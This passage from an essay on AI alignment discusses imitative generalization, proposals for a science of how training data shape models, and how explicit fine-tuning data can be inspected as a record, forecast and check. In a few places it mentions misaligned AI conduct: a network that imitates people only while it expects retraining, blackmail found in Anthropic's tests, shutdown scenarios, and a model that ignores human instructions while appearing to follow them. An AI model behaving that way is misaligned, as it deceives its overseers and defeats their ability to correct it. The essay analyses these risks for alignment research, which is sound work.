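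A simplified form of his proposal is called *imitative generalization*. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with Christiano, illustrated it with photographs of dogs. The labeled photos show huskies only on snow, while the new, unlabeled ones also show huskies on grass. A network could fit the labeled photos by learning that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or by learning that any photo with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. People would find the second rule absurd even if they had never heard of huskies, but an untrained network has no background knowledge that counts against it.

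The procedure has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various written assumptions are, and how well each one predicts the labels of individual photos. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgment.
2. A search looks for the assumptions z with the highest combined score for plausibility and fit.
3. People use the winning assumptions to label a random sample of the new photos.
4. A network learns to imitate those labels and then labels the rest of the new photos.

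The score in the second step is the logarithm of prior times likelihood from Bayes' rule:

**score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)**

P(z) is the plausibility that people assign to the assumptions, and the sum measures how well the assumptions predict each label y from its photo x. Suppose that there are 200 labeled photos, that each rule gives every correct label a probability of 0.95, and that people give the description of the dog a plausibility of one in a hundred and the pixel rule one in a million. (These numbers are illustrative.)

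| Assumption | Plausibility (log) | Fit to 200 photos (log) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −4.6 | −10.3 | −14.9 |
| A photo that is mostly white at the bottom shows a husky | −13.8 | −10.3 | −24.1 |

The descriptions fit the data equally well, so the choice between them depends on how plausible people find each one, and they favor the description of the dog by 10,000 to one. People then label the huskies on grass correctly. The final network learns from a random sample of the photos it will label, so it never has to extrapolate from snow to grass.

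If this worked for language models, much of the prior would be as readable as training data, because the assumptions behind the model's generalizations would be written down. The proposal is a long way from that. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Barnes said in an interview that they had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, only what looked like the right sort of direction.

One obstacle is the length of the assumptions. A few sentences may be enough for huskies, but assumptions that let a model surpass human experts might fill a library. Judging whether the whole library is plausible is much harder, although a person labeling a photo could look up the page on wolf-like dogs. If the library contained just 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, the probability that all of them were true would be about 0.004%, and one certainly false statement would make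 it zero.

Real statements aren't independent, so the probability that all of them are true depends on how they are related. In 2022, Geoffrey Irving considered whether people could judge small groups of statements and combine the results, and used a four-sided die to show that this can fail. Take the statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4". Any two of them are both true with probability 1/4, and so are all three, because a roll of 1 satisfies every statement. Now replace the last statement with "the roll is 2 or 3". Any two are still both true with probability 1/4, but all three can never be true together. Someone who judged only pairs couldn't tell a set of assumptions that might be right from one that contradicts itself.

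Irving also doubted that people could divide the library into independent parts. A text-generating model can produce a series of statements that shifts gradually from a description of huskies to the color of ripe tomatoes, with each statement closely related to its neighbors, so there is no natural place to draw a boundary.

A further objection is that useful assumptions might have to contain everything an ordinary network would learn from the data. Christiano later came to think they would have to reflect that network's structure, and Irving suspected they would end up being its weights. People would then still have to interpret a network, which written assumptions were supposed to avoid.

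The last step has weaknesses too. Training on a random sample makes the network reliable on average, but rare failures can escape notice. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being terrible, a check of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of finding no terrible ones, and the next 10,000 answers have a 63% chance of including at least one. A capable network might also imitate people only while it expects to be retrained for doing otherwise, and the scheme doesn't rule this out.

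Even so, the proposal clarifies that to inspect a prior, people would need the model's assumptions in a form they could read and would need to know that the model used them when it generalized.

### The case for a science of training data

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment needs a theory of how data produce structure inside a network. Most alignment methods change the training data. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines how the network behaves in new situations. Developers choose the data and can test the behavior, but they understand little about the structure that connects them. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in quite different ways.

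Their main theoretical argument adds something to the earlier odds calculations, in which the prior mattered because two readings fitted the data equally well. They use a result by the statistician Sumio Watanabe to show that a simple solution can win even when it fits *worse*. Let Δℓ be the additional average error of the simple solution, and let Δλ be the additional complexity of the accurate one. With n examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the simple solution roughly as long as

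**n · Δℓ < Δλ · log n**

The left side grows faster than the right, so enough data will eventually favor the accurate solution. But with illustrative values of 0.001 for Δℓ and 10 for Δλ, that takes about 117,000 examples. A developer could describe the right behavior perfectly and still get a model that learns a simplified version and handles some of the described cases incorrectly.

The formula is an approximation for ideal Bayesian learning on large datasets, which differs from ordinary training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers trained on regression problems approached a simpler solution before moving to a more complex one, as predicted. In that experiment, however, the simpler solution generalized, while the complex one relied on memorization. Simplicity can therefore help or harm alignment, depending on which solution is simple.

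They call for progress in interpretability, which would let people read the structure a network has learned, and in what they term "patterning", which would let developers choose data knowing what structure it will produce. With both, developers could plan around the prior instead of discovering it by accident.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also discuss two opposing views, one of which is that experiments are enough, since machine learning has come this far with very little theory. They reply that steam engines also began with practical tinkering, but engineers needed thermodynamics once they pushed the engines to dangerous pressures. Anthropic's work on blackmail partly supports both sides. The company greatly reduced the behavior by trying many datasets and measuring the results, without the kind of theory Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want. But it needed a test that revealed the failure.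 Experiments are much less useful for questions whose answers people can't check, or for situations too dangerous to stage.

The other view is that the relationship between data and behavior is too complicated to understand, so effort should go to safeguards during use and to policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that fairly simple tools have already found interpretable structure in large models, but they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. They give reasons to want a science of how data shapes behavior, but developers have to choose training data now, without one.

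### What readers of the data contribute

The difficulty of inspecting priors doesn't by itself show that explicit data are easier to inspect. When someone reads the jacket refusal and concludes that the model will refuse to help with crimes, the reader is supplying the rule about crimes. The exchange fits other rules equally well, but the reader's own prior favors this one. Reading examples feels informative because human readers usually agree about what an example means, but their agreement doesn't show that the model learns the same rule.

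A dataset also has no definite lesson apart from a learner. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, the same number sequences gave a Qwen model a strong preference for cats and barely affected a Llama model. So if inspecting training data means finding out what a model will do after learning from it, the data alone can't be enough. On this argument, coverage has no real advantage, because its apparent transparency depends on a prior that nobody can see.

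The argument is sound about prediction, but people also inspect training data for other reasons. A developer can list and publish the training examples. An outsider who knows nothing about neural networks can object to one of them, such as an answer about borrowing a neighbor's ladder without asking, and accept the rest. The developer can find out who added the example and why, then change or delete it. When Murray and colleagues removed the questions about false inventions and retrained the model, they could measure the effect.

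None of this is possible for a tendency spread across billions of weights. Nobody has a list of its parts, and nobody decided to include it. Developers can alter it by changing the pretraining corpus or training the model further, but this may alter many other things too.

These uses of inspection are easy to confuse with prediction. A record of what the developer asked for differs from a forecast of what the model will learn, and both differ from a check of what it did learn.

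| | Explicit data | Priors |
|---|---|---|
| Record of what was asked for | Good, though examples can be ambiguous or conflict | Almost none |
| Forecast of what will be learned | Weak without the model | Weak without the data |
| Check of what was learned | Supply specific tests, but passing them proves little about other cases | Can suggest where to look, but rarely supply a test with a known answer |

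### Record, forecast and check

The clearest advantage of explicit data is that they record what the developer asked the model to do. If a model helps a user plan a theft, anyone with access to the training set can check whether the examples called for that. They can then tell whether the examples were bad or the model misinterpreted good ones, and these problems need different solutions.

Written principles share this advantage with coverage, because they also provide a record. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) shows how people can find contradictions in such a document. The researchers generated over 300,000 requests that bring two values into conflict, such as whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less, and compared the answers of twelve commercial models. They also tested five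 OpenAI models against OpenAI's published *model specification*, its written rules for how its models should behave. Requests on which models disagreed strongly were 5 to 13 times as likely to make all five OpenAI models violate the specification. Many of these requests exposed contradictions in the document, for example between assuming that users have good intentions and refusing to provide risky information. Because the rules are written down, OpenAI can revise the contradictory passages.

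But the study also shows that readers can disagree about what a document asks for. Three AI models judged whether responses complied with the specification, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues say that people would also find these interpretations subjective. A training example is more precise because it pairs a particular prompt with the response the developer wants, though people can still disagree about how far to generalize from it.

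Explicit data have much less of an advantage in forecasting what a model will learn. Machine-learning researchers who read the datasets that Ye and colleagues had selected for surprise predicted the results only a little better than chance, so even a complete record of the data can be a poor basis for a forecast. Knowing only the prior is no better, because a developer who knew all of a model's associations could still have no idea what it would learn from a dataset that nobody had described.

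A forecast therefore needs both the data and the model, and even then it can be far off. Wang and colleagues' method correctly predicted that fine-tuning on the panda data would make Qwen2.5-32B name pandas more often, but it predicted a rate of 23.2% and the actual rate was 63.4%. A trial fine-tune on the actual model is probably the most reliable forecast, although some of the side effects that Ye and colleagues found didn't reappear when they repeated the training. Reading the data still helps developers list the possible interpretations and write examples that distinguish between them.

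To check the effects of training, people have to test the trained model. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B with the originals. The changes in misalignment varied by model and by category of behavior, and both families became safer on copyright on average. The study concludes that each fine-tuned model needs its own evaluation in each category.

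Explicit data make such evaluations easier to design. For example, anyone can give the model the jacket request, with the same instructions and context as in training, and see whether it declines. If it doesn't, training failed to teach something the developer explicitly asked for. Testers can then change the item, the wording and the available tools to find out how far the behavior generalizes. This is a concrete example of an advantage that Anthropic's constitution attributes to rules, that they make violations easier to identify.

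The data can also help testers find side effects. Dubiński and colleagues knew to try a classroom message because the educational training prompts mentioned teaching. Someone with only the finished model would have had to guess that cue from among many others. Priors can suggest tests too, as when stories about rebellious AI lead researchers to try a shutdown scenario, but they don't specify the right response, which people have to supply from another source.

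These tests are limited by how models generalize. A correct answer to the jacket request shows only that the model fits that example. Once a developer trains a model on a set of scenarios, good results on them become weaker evidence about how it will behave in different ones, as Anthropic found with its honeypots. Explicit data therefore does make checking easier, but this advantage is greatest for the training cases themselves and declines as situations become less like them.

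### Pretraining text is readable too

Someone might object that the acquired prior also came from text, so people can in principle list, search and edit the pretraining corpus just as they can fine-tuning data. If so, explicit data would have no special advantage, since inspecting the prior would only mean opening different files.

Explicit data is easier to inspect partly because there is less of it. RoBERTa-base, a small model by current standards, learned from about 30 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about a thousand years to read them. Anthropic's three million tokens of difficult advice would take about a month. But this difference is only one of degree, since large fine-tuning sets are also too long for anyone to read in full, and software can search either kind of text.

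It matters more that pretraining data doesn't show what the developer intended. In a fine-tuning example, the assistant's response is what the developer wants the model to say in that situation. A novel in which a computer murders its crew is in the pretraining corpus because someone collected a lot of text, not because the developer wants murderous computers. Nobody can hold the developer to the novel as they could to a fine-tuning example. A reader who finds it therefore learns about a possible cause of the model's behavior, but not what the developer asked for.

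Some important patterns also aren't stated in any particular document. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a very capable model could learn from human records that people make comparatively poor decisions. It might then stop giving real weight to human instructions while appearing to follow them. It could learn this from millions of accurate, unobjectionable accounts of human error, so an editor would have no obvious passage to delete. Removing them all would remove much of history and science.

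The objection is right about text that developers add to pretraining on purpose. Tice and colleagues chose descriptions of AI systems to influence how the resulting assistants would behave, and Anthropic wrote stories about an AI that follows its constitution. These documents have a known purpose, and outsiders could dispute them one by one if the developers published them. For record-keeping, they belong with explicit data, even though they work by changing the prior. They are less useful for checking, because a story that shows an AI accepting shutdown gracefully doesn't specify what the model should say to a user who wants to steal a jacket.
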